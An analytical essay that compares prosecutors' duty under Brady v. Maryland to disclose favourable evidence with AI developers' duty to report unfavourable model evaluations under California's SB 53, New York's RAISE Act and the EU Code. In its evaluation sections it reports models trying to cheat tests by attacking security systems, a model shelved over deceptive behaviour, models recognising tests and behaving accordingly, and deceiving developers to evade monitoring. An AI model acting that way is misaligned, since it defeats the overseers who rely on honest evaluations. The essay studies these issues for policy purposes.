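# Self-reporting under a conflict of interest: what prosecutors' failures to disclose evidence teach AI developers

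## What does it mean to make someone report evidence against their own case?

In the United States, prosecutors must give the defence evidence that weakens their own case if it is important enough. This duty is called the Brady rule, after the 1963 case that established it. AI developers are coming under a comparable duty. They test their own models before release, and laws and public promises increasingly commit them to publish the results, including those that count against release.

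Both duties call for a conflicted self-report, meaning a required report that harms its author if it is accurate. A tax return is a familiar example, since people often pay more if they fill it in honestly. Courts have been ruling on prosecutors' duty for more than sixty years, while AI developers' duty is only a few years old.

### The Brady rule

On the night of 27 June 1958, John Brady and Donald Boblit ambushed William Brooks, a friend of Brady's, on a road in Maryland. They wanted his new car for a bank robbery. One of them strangled Brooks with a shirt. At his trial Brady admitted taking part and said that Boblit had done the killing, so the only real dispute was whether the jury should spare Brady's life.

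Brady's lawyer asked the prosecutor for Boblit's statements to the police. Boblit had made five, according to *The Story of Brady v. Maryland* (Bibas, 2005). He blamed Brady in four, but in the fifth, dated 9 July, he admitted strangling Brooks himself. The prosecutor handed over the four and kept the fifth, which gave the impression that there were no others. (The prosecutor later maintained that he had handed over none of them, but the courts seem to have believed Brady's lawyer.) Brady went to death row. A new lawyer found the confession only by reading the transcript of Boblit's separate trial, where the same prosecutor had tried to use it.

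In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process when they withhold favourable evidence that the defence has requested, if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment. The rule applies "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution". The Court reasoned that the rule exists to protect the defendant from an unfair trial, and a trial can be just as unfair when the prosecutor meant no harm. Justice Byron White objected that nobody had asked the Court to decide the due process question, and he would have left it to legislators and rule-makers.

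Brady gained less than the fame of the case suggests. He won a new hearing on punishment only, because Boblit's confession could not have cleared him of first-degree murder. Maryland's court had doubted that the confession would have helped him much even on punishment, since Boblit also described Brady in it as the one who wanted the victim strangled. As Bibas recounts, the state never held the hearing. The governor eventually commuted the sentence to life, and Brady left prison on parole after eighteen years.

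In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Strickler v. Greene* (1999) the justices set out what a defendant must show to establish a Brady violation:

- The evidence is favourable to the defendant. It may be exculpatory, which means that it tends to show that the defendant is not guilty or deserves a lighter sentence, or it may be impeachment evidence, which gives reason to doubt a witness.
- The state suppressed it, "either willfully or inadvertently".
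- The suppression caused prejudice. Courts usually discuss this element as materiality: there must be a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the outcome.

All of these have to be present. Strickler, whom Virginia had sentenced to death, proved favourability and suppression. A detective's notes and a witness's letters cast serious doubt on the most vivid eyewitness testimony at his trial, and his lawyer had not received all of them. He still lost, because the Court thought the remaining evidence would have convicted him. Materiality still decides cases this way. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says Exculpatory Info Can't Undo Murder Conviction* reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court left a 1995 murder conviction standing although the prosecution had withheld impeachment evidence about two witnesses.

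As a legal term, "reasonable probability" means that the withheld evidence, taken together, undermines confidence in the verdict. The defendant does not have to show that an acquittal was more likely than not. A defendant who meets this standard usually gets a new trial, which the state may still win.

### Deals with witnesses, and what the police know

The original rule left some obvious gaps. One concerned evidence that bears only on whether the jury should believe a witness. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the witness was Robert Taliento, a bank teller and the only person who linked John Giglio to a set of forged money orders. A prosecutor named DiPaola had promised Taliento that he would not be charged if he testified. Another prosecutor, Golden, tried the case. He swore that DiPaola had assured him there was no promise, and the government told the jury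 that Taliento had "received no promises that he would not be indicted".

The Court ordered a new trial. It held that the Brady rule covers impeachment evidence, at least where the verdict may depend on the witness. It did not decide which of the two prosecutors was telling the truth, because a prosecutor's office counts as one entity and a promise by one of its lawyers is a promise by the government. It made no difference whether the office kept the promise from the jury negligently or deliberately. Large offices would have to set up procedures to pass such information along.

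*The Brady Materiality Standard* (Garrett and Gershowitz, 2026) examines more than 100 rulings from 2015 to 2019 in which courts found withheld evidence favourable but not material. Most of that evidence concerned witnesses: old convictions, secret plea deals, and earlier statements that did not match the testimony. Fewer than one case in ten involved forensic evidence. The problem in *Giglio* also still occurs. In August 2026, Connecticut's highest court ordered a murder retrial because a prosecutor had failed to correct misleading testimony that a key witness had no "deal" (Law360, *Conn. Justices Order Murder Retrial Over 'Misleading' Deal*).

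Another gap concerned evidence that the prosecutor never sees. In 1984 a man shot Dolores Dye outside a New Orleans supermarket and drove off in her car. Two days later an informant known as Beanie, who had the car, led the police to Curtis Kyles. Kyles argued in his defence that Beanie had framed him. Before trial his lawyer asked for any exculpatory or impeachment evidence, and the prosecution answered that there was "no exculpatory evidence of any nature".

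The state in fact held a good deal of evidence that favored Kyles. Six eyewitnesses' statements to the police ranged from 17 to 28 for the killer's age and from about five feet four to nearly six feet for his height. Beanie had told the police several versions of his story, and evidence tied him to other crimes at the same supermarket and to another murder. Kyles's car was not on the police list of cars parked at the scene that evening. The first jury could not agree, but a second convicted Kyles, and he was sentenced to death.

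Louisiana argued that the police had not shown some of this evidence to the prosecutor until after the trial. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. A prosecutor has a duty to learn of evidence favourable to the defence that is known to anyone acting for the government in the case, including the police. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the police would in effect decide what a fair trial requires. Lawyers use the term "prosecution team" for the prosecutors, police, laboratories and agencies whose knowledge the law attributes to the prosecutor. The Court also noted that the duty to disclose no longer depends on a request from the defence, a condition it had dropped by 1985.

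### Why the duty is conflicted

The U.S. Supreme Court has never required prosecutors to open their whole file to the defence. They have to hand over only the items that favour the defence. So the person trying to win the case searches the file and judges which parts would help the opponent. Afterwards, that person is usually the only one who knows what was not disclosed. The Court gave this as its reason for putting the responsibility on the prosecution, "which alone can know what is undisclosed", but it also makes the prosecutor's decisions very hard for anyone else to check.

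Even a stricter rule that required prosecutors to disclose every favourable item would leave them with judgement calls, because whether an item is favourable often depends on the rest of the evidence. The Court made this point in reply to Louisiana, which had asked for some leeway in making such calls.

Justice Thurgood Marshall gave perhaps the clearest account of the conflict in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Bagley* (1985). He wrote that prosecutors are zealous advocates by trade, yet the Brady rule requires them to search their files for anything that could undermine their own case. He was not surprised that prosecutors often overlook or downplay such material, many of them in complete good faith.

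Marshall took his example from a 1967 talk by Newman, a federal prosecutor who later became a judge. Newman asked a roomful of state prosecutors to imagine that several witnesses to a bank robbery had identified their defendant, but another customer had looked at the suspect and said he was not the man. Would they give the defence that customer's name? Newman thought this was the easiest case he could devise, but "only two hands went up". This is an anecdote from four years after *Brady*. Marshall conceded that prosecutors had since come to know the rule better, but he did not think the pressures on them had changed.

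Those pressures come partly from career incentives. Bibas notes that prosecutors with many convictions and few losses get promotions and good jobs in private practice. Prosecutors also face defence lawyers who owe them no similar candour. Legal systems can choose to divide the work differently. In much of continental Europe, judges gather the evidence and question the witnesses themselves, so the search isn't left to someone trying to win the case.

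### Evaluations and model reports

An evaluation is a test of an AI model, and the main ones take place before release. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, especially anything dangerous. Others test how it behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave, or how well its safeguards withstand people's attempts to get around them.

All of these appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how the company behind ChatGPT tested its model GPT-6 Astra for hacking ability. OpenAI began with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Astra scored 100% on one that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that material from the test might have entered the model's training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.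 Experts then tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

To test behaviour, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. To test safeguards, OpenAI measured how often each model refused forbidden requests disguised by known tricks. Astra refused 91.5% of them and the older model refused 59%. OpenAI chose both tests, ran them and wrote up the results.

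The write-up goes into a model report, which developers usually call a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins with the areas the company evaluated before release and its assessment of the risk in the model's behaviour. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside reviewer who reads these reports regularly describes a recent one as more than 200 pages long and treats that length as normal. Developers also revise the reports after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 had a list of corrections two days after the model's release, and in September OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card saying it had updated some of the tests of the model's behaviour.

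An unfavourable result is a finding that a model is more dangerous, less well behaved or less well safeguarded than its developer would like to report. Such a result can lead the developer to slow its own work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties levels of danger to the protections a model must have. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the framework's "Critical" level for its model Astra, and that it was pausing the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

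By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and was limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned customers that the new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the Critical rating first among the things to know about the launch. Anthropic handles a similar problem by offering one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to its *System Card* (2026), the form for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

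OpenAI did not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The problems included deceptive behaviour, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Such a finding is worse for a developer than a high hacking score, which at least shows that the model is capable. We know about all of these results because someone disclosed them, so they illustrate how unfavourable results can harm a developer but don't show how many others went undisclosed.

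### How the two duties line up

The terms can mislead, because favourable evidence in a criminal case corresponds to an unfavourable test result in AI. Criminal law calls evidence "exculpatory" or "favourable" when it helps the defendant, but the prosecutor holds that evidence and has to hand it over even though it hurts the prosecution's case. A test result is "unfavourable" when it hurts the developer, who likewise holds it and has to report it.

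| | Criminal case | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Prosecutor | Developer |
| Who else may hold the facts | Police, laboratories, agencies | Internal test teams |
| What the reporter would rather not disclose | Favourable evidence | Unfavourable result |
| Where it should appear | Disclosure to the defence | Model report |
| Who needs it | Defence | Regulator or public |
| What depends on it | Trial | Release decision |

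A test in which the model deceived its testers corresponds to the bank customer's statement that this was not the man. Impeachment evidence corresponds to anything that gives reason to doubt a reassuring result. Suppose a model scores well on an honesty test, but the testers see signs that it recognised the test and behaved accordingly. A developer that publishes the score without mentioning those signs has done roughly what the government did when it told Giglio's jury that Taliento had received no promise.

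## What must AI developers disclose about their own models?

Laws on AI developers mostly require them to publish a safety plan, summarise the risks they found, and report serious incidents. The European Union requires the most, including individual test results, but developers send those to a regulator in confidence. None of these laws contains anything quite like the Brady rule, which can require a prosecutor to give the defence a particular document.

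### Which laws apply

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only American state law of this kind already in operation. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer of such a model has some basic duties, such as publishing the model's release date and intended uses. "Large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have more demanding duties, and only they face the law's fines. The legislature noted that the major companies already published safety plans voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

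New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a renegotiated version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's law closely, often word for word. It differs mainly in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations, and a regulator that can add reporting duties. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, and another state office opened registration for developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

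Illinois has passed a third law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties to publish a safety plan and to hire an outside auditor every year begin only in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

All three state laws deal only with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

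Congress has not replaced these laws with a federal one. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)), but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months later the states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat in the House have drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, and California may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is about as strict as the state's own.

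The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

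The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. A company that signs and follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act, while a company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. Its lead drafters warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updated it.

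| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) |
| What the public sees | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments and results at release | Same as California | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
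| What only the government sees | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same as California | Full report on the model before it goes on the market; incident reports |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
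| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets; anything that endangers cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Same as California | Commercially sensitive details in public summaries; almost nothing in the AI Office's copy |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

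The fines differ greatly. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be €300 million, while New York and Illinois both set limits of $1 million and $3 million.

### Plans, summaries, incidents and test results

A safety framework is a company's plan for managing catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, the framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it uses outside testers. The company writes the framework itself, but it violates the law if it doesn't follow it, even if no law would otherwise have required the step it skipped. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But a framework contains no test results, because the company writes it before it has any.

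When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may meet this duty by including the summaries in its model report. The law does not require it to list the tests or publish the scores. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that outsiders can check a developer's claims more easily.

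Developers also use their models internally, often before anyone else can. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California and New York both exempt these summaries from their public records laws.

A critical safety incident is something much worse than a bad score. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
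- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that does not require actual harm, but the law excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceives testers who are checking whether it will, the developer has no incident to report, even though such tests are the most likely to expose deception. If the model did the same thing during ordinary work inside the company, and the risk was serious enough, the developer would have to tell California within 15 days. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers might run fewer such tests if they had to report every failure as an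 incident.

The public does not see the incident reports either. From January 2027, California will publish an anonymised, aggregated account of them each year.

None of the state laws requires a developer to routinely hand over a particular test result, but the EU Code does. Before a model goes on the market, a company that has signed the Code must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. According to the law firm BCLP, the report details how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. It is separate from the system card that a developer publishes. The Code asks for all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risk, with a description of how the company ran each evaluation and a few random samples of the model's output. The samples let the regulator judge a test without relying only on the company's description. The Commission can also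 demand information or access to a model, whether or not the company has signed.

### Following one bad result

Suppose a large developer's framework sets a threshold of 60% on a biology test. A model that scores higher might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, so the company has promised to add safeguards before releasing any such model. Two weeks before a new model launches in California, New York and the EU, the test team finds that it scores 68%.

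In California, the company does not have to tell anyone outside it about the score that day. The score is not an incident, because no one has come to harm and the model has not deceived its developer. The company must still follow its framework, so it has to add the safeguards. By launch day, it must also publish a summary of its biology assessment and the results. The summary could probably leave out the 68% figure and say only that the model crossed the company's threshold and that the company added safeguards.

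The company might be able to say even less. Suppose the engineers add the safeguards, the team repeats the test, and the model now scores 35%. A summary stating that the released model stayed below the threshold would be true, but it would hide that the model is dangerous if someone gets around the safeguards. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an attorney general could argue that the summary was one. The company could answer that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the law accepts as a defence.

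Or the company could raise the threshold. If it did so the day after the test, to 70%, it would have 30 days under SB 53 to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public might not learn of the change until more than two weeks after the launch. A launch report that relied on the new threshold without mentioning the old one might itself be misleading, but the company would not yet have missed the deadline for publishing the framework. The EU Code requires signatories to have a confirmed framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and to keep a log of how and why they changed the framework in each later version.

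California's Office of Emergency Services might never receive the biology score, because the regular summaries it gets cover risks from the company's own use of its models, and this test is about what a customer might do. The score could also stay private if the company cancelled the launch, because a developer has to publish only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to others for purposes besides development or testing. Similarly, a prosecutor who drops a case has no trial to disclose evidence for, but the defendant then goes free, while a developer that cancels a launch can keep using the model internally.

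Both situations came up in 2026. OpenAI disclosed Astra's possible "Critical" rating almost four weeks before the release, although SB 53 as written would have allowed it to wait and publish a summary on launch day. The law also did not require a public report on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had not deployed it.

If the same test took place in 2027, New York's law would change little at first. The company would have to provide the same summary at launch, and the score would still not count as an incident. But the state's regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could in principle require companies to report results that cross a threshold. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor with access to the company's unredacted documents might find the 68% score, though perhaps only months after the launch.

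The EU's AI Office would be the most likely regulator to see the number. Under the Code, the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable before it puts the model on the market. If it isn't, the company must add protections and assess the model again. Its report to the AI Office should then include both the 68% and the 35%, because both help explain the risk. The AI Office would have the result by launch, roughly two weeks after the test. It would keep the report confidential, and the public might see only a general description.

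### Where the developer decides

At almost every step in this example the company makes a judgement that affects what it has to disclose:

- **Which tests to run.** No state law names a test. A company that never runs the biology test has no bad score to summarise. The Code requires evaluations and expects them to meet the current state of the art, but the company still chooses them.
- **Where to set the threshold.** SB 53 refers to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". Under the Code, too, companies set their own levels of risk and decide what is acceptable, although they have to justify both to the AI Office.
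- **Which risks are significant.** The state laws cover risks that are foreseeable, material and very large. A test showing that a model often lies to its users, or helps with small frauds, would usually fall outside them.
- **Whether a changed model needs a new report.** Only a "substantially modified" model does, and the company's own framework describes how it decides what is substantial.
- **How much detail to give.** The state laws do not say how long or how specific a summary must be.
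- **What to redact.** The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It has to keep the original for five years.
- **When it knows about an incident.** California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, which leaves less room to put off a conclusion.
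- **How often to report on internal use.** A developer in California may choose another "reasonable schedule" in place of every three months. In New York the regulator has to agree to it.

Some of this discretion is hard to avoid. A list of tests written into law would probably not be useful two years later, and a full description of a biology test might help someone build a biological weapon. The choice of tests matters most, because it determines whether an unfavourable result exists. Redactions are easier to check, since the original survives. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would have outside verifiers check them every year, and *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a wider proposal for audits by state-licensed firms.

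The state laws are also more lenient about honest mistakes than *Brady*, under which good faith is no excuse. A developer that makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk does not violate SB 53 if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. This exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that fails to publish a required summary.

A defendant has a lawyer with a strong incentive to look for missing evidence, and can ask a court for a new trial. Nobody has a comparable role under the AI laws. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and New York's Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. An attorney general who reads a summary has no obvious way to tell that it omits a 68% figure.

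The test team would know, however. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for doing so or make them sign a contract that forbids it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's Act contains none.

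## How often do prosecutors withhold favourable evidence?

Nobody knows how often American prosecutors withhold favourable evidence. American courts find about 20 Brady violations a year among millions of criminal cases, but they can rule only on evidence that has come to light. The best figures come from England and Wales, where inspectors check samples of prosecutors' files. They have found that prosecutors often make mistakes at first but correct most of them. In roughly 1% to 5% of contested cases, though, the prosecutor had still not agreed to disclose some favourable evidence at the last point the inspectors checked.

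### Violations that courts have found

Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher (2024), in *The Brady Database*, studied 808 Brady claims that American courts decided from 2015 to 2019. The courts found violations in 81 (10%). Defendants who won had waited ten years on average. Prosecutors were responsible for most of the violations and the police for the rest. Despite their elite reputation, federal prosecutors committed a disproportionate share of the violations. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *The Brady Database*, the database now holds more than 1,300 cases, covering every claim from those years that its compilers could find.

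The 10% is the share of claims that succeeded, so we can't apply it to prosecutions in which nobody made a claim. A claim can also fail even though the prosecutor withheld favourable evidence. Moreno (2023) reports in *Louisiana Has A Brady Crisis. Can The Supreme Court Fix It?* that a 2014 study by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers examined 620 federal cases. Prosecutors had withheld favourable information in 145 of them (23%), but judges sided with the government in 86% of those 145, which leaves about 20 violations (3% of all the cases). Much of the gap between such figures comes from the materiality test, which Garrett and Gershowitz found that courts often use to excuse withholding favourable evidence.

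McAward (2025), in *Understanding Brady Violations*, counted only successful claims, but over a longer period. She found 386 violations from 2004 to 2022, the largest such collection so far. That is about 20 a year, close to the 16 a year in the Garrett study. The two rates are similar partly because both studies rely on court decisions, so they miss the same cases.

The known violations are concentrated in certain places and crimes. Most of those McAward identified came from a small number of states, and 49% were in homicide cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Two New Law Review Articles Highlight Cause and Effect of Brady Violations*. Lawyers suing the New Orleans prosecutors' office commissioned Laurie Levenson, a law professor, to compare New Orleans with places whose prosecutors had similar caseloads. From 1963 to August 2019, she found 37 violations in New Orleans,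 10 in St. Louis, 6 in and around Memphis and 4 in Atlanta. Some of the difference may come from how hard people looked in each city. But even in New Orleans, the total is fewer than one violation a year, and legal scholar Ellen Yaroshefsky calls Louisiana an outlier. Either prosecutors there nearly always complied, or most of their violations were never discovered.

### People whom the authorities later cleared

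The National Registry of Exonerations lists convicted people whom the authorities have completely cleared because of new evidence of innocence. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2021) analysed the registry's first 2,400 cases. Concealing exculpatory evidence was the most common kind of official misconduct, occurring in 44% of them. Prosecutors did most of the concealing, though police also did a good deal of it.

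The share may be higher among recent exonerations. *Planning Brady's Comeback* (Miller, 2022) puts it at nearly 60% for people exonerated since 2020. Many of these people went to prison decades ago, so this figure doesn't show that prosecutors are now withholding evidence more often.

These percentages cover only convictions that turned out to be wrong, and concealed evidence is bound to be overrepresented in such cases. Hiding evidence of innocence makes a jury more likely to convict an innocent person, and discovering it later can clear that person.

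A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 convictions involved concealed evidence, and that each of those 50 was 15 times as likely as each of the others to end in exoneration. The 50 would then produce as many exonerations as 750 of the others. Concealment would appear in 44% of exonerations (750 out of 750 + 950), even though it occurred in only 5% of convictions. Nobody knows the real multiple, and if it were 2 instead of 15, the same 44% would imply that concealment occurred in about 28% of convictions.

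### Why most cases never enter the count

Most American convictions come from guilty pleas. In those cases there is no trial testimony to compare with what the police wrote down, and usually nobody re-examines the file afterwards. A defendant who pleads guilty without knowing about a helpful witness may never find out.

Even after a trial, whether the defence learns of withheld evidence can depend on luck. A Louisiana jury sentenced David Brown to death in 2011 for his part in the killing of a prison guard during an attempted escape. Four months later, prosecutors gave his lawyers a statement in which another prisoner said that Barry Edge, one of Brown's co-defendants, had admitted deciding with a third man to kill the guard. They shared it only because they planned to use it against Edge at his trial. John Brady's lawyer had learned of Boblit's confession in much the same way half a century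 earlier.

The trial court ordered a new sentencing hearing for Brown, but Louisiana's highest court reversed. Prosecutors argued that the statement was neither favourable nor material. Whoever was right, a study that counts violations would leave this case out.

Defendants also need a reason to keep pursuing a claim. If a claim takes ten years to succeed, someone serving two years for burglary will be free long before then, but someone serving life for murder has little to lose by continuing. This probably explains much of why homicide cases make up a large share of known violations. It may not explain all of it, since Gross and colleagues found that misconduct in general was more common in exonerations for more serious crimes.

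### Estimating the total

The detection rate is the share of all withheld items that outsiders eventually discover. If we knew it, we could estimate the total with simple division:

true count = observed count ÷ detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for Brady violations, so the table below is only an illustration. It applies three assumed rates to McAward's 386 violations and supposes, for simplicity, that courts recognise every violation that comes to light.

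| Assumed detection rate | True count, 2004–2022 | True count per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 772 | 41 |
| 20% | 1,930 | 102 |
| 5% | 7,720 | 406 |

The lower the detection rate, the more a small error in it changes the estimated total. A single rate for all crimes is also unrealistic. Suppose outsiders discover half of the violations in homicide cases but only 5% of those in other cases. McAward's count would then imply about 380 violations in homicide cases and 3,900 in other cases. Homicide cases would account for 9% of all violations, even though they account for about half of the known ones. Reformers who looked only at known violations would focus too heavily on homicide cases.

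But the totals in the table are all small compared with the number of prosecutions. If violations occurred in 1% of a million convictions a year, 20 known violations a year would mean that only 0.2% were detected. That rate is conceivable if hardly anyone re-examines guilty pleas, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### Opening the files in England and Wales

Inspectors in England and Wales avoid most of these problems because they choose which files to open. They can find an undisclosed item even if the defence never hears of it, and they know how many files they examined. They mainly inspect the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions that begin with a police investigation. An independent body called HMCPSI inspects the CPS.

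The legal duty there is broader than the Brady rule. The police must list all relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use. At the first stage, called initial disclosure, the prosecutor marks each item as disclosable or not, and must disclose anything that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or help the defendant's. The prosecutor must review the material again after the defence has set out its case in writing. The duty applies at both stages even if the item would probably not change the verdict, so some of the failures that inspectors find would not be Brady violations.

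*Making it fair* (2017), by the inspectorates of prosecutors (HMCPSI) and police (HMIC), examined 90 randomly chosen files from contested cases in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes. The sample excluded the most complex cases, which specialist units handle. Prosecutors fully met the duty of initial disclosure in only 20 files (22%). They often lost marks for not recording their reasons, so this figure reflects paperwork as well as substance. The inspectors found a complete failure to disclose favourable evidence in two files (2%) and a lesser failure, such as late disclosure, in another 30. With a sample of 90, the true share of complete failures could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 8%.

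The same inspectors also examined 56 cases that the CPS itself had recorded as failing because of disclosure problems. Of these, 39 (70%) were complete failures. Someone who saw only these cases would have badly misjudged ordinary ones, and people who rely on exonerations run the same risk.

One defendant in the inspection spent more than six months in custody on a robbery charge. He said from the start that the supposed victim was a violent drug dealer who had robbed him. Police intelligence supported his account, but neither the police nor the CPS looked for it until the prosecution's advocate reviewed the case just before trial. The prosecution then offered no evidence, and the court dismissed the case. Because he was never convicted, a count of overturned convictions would not include him.

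HMCPSI then reported on two larger inspections, both under the title *Disclosure of unused material in the Crown Court*. The first report came out in January 2020 and the second, a follow-up, in December 2020.

| | 2017 | January 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the sample | 90 | 555 | 280 |
| Prosecutor met the duty of initial disclosure | 22%, counting paperwork for all items | 70%, for favourable items | 45%, for favourable items |
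| Favourable evidence wrongly marked "not disclosable" at first | Not counted | 46 files (8%) | 53 files (19%) |
| Failure at the last point checked | 2 files (2%) | 8 files (1%) | 13 files (5%) |

Prosecutors corrected most of the early mistakes at the second review. In the January report, only five of the 46 errors remained after it, but prosecutors made the same mistake in three other files at that stage. Of the defendants in these eight cases, three had pleaded guilty and two had been convicted at trial. In the December sample, eight of the 13 cases ended in conviction.

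The last row of the table may be too high because the inspectors could have missed some late disclosures. In both 2020 inspections they generally stopped about two weeks before the trial date, and in the second they also had no access to the court's digital system.

It may also be too low, because an item that never reached the file is hard to find. The police lists in the January sample were complete and accurate in only 21% of cases, and the most common fault was leaving items out. In December the inspectors saw evidence that the police had failed to keep relevant material in 4% of cases and had failed to record it in 2%. The defence asked a court to order disclosure in six of the 555 January cases. The inspectors took this as a sign that defence lawyers were satisfied, which seems too generous because a lawyer can hardly request an item missing from the list.

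The fall from 70% to 45% doesn't prove that prosecutors got worse during 2019, because the two samples differed. The second had more defendants in custody, whose cases the police put together in a hurry, and no rape cases, which prosecutors had generally handled better. In about 29 of the December files, prosecutors' main mistake at the first stage with non-disclosable material was to disclose it, but they wrongly held back favourable evidence in nearly twice as many.

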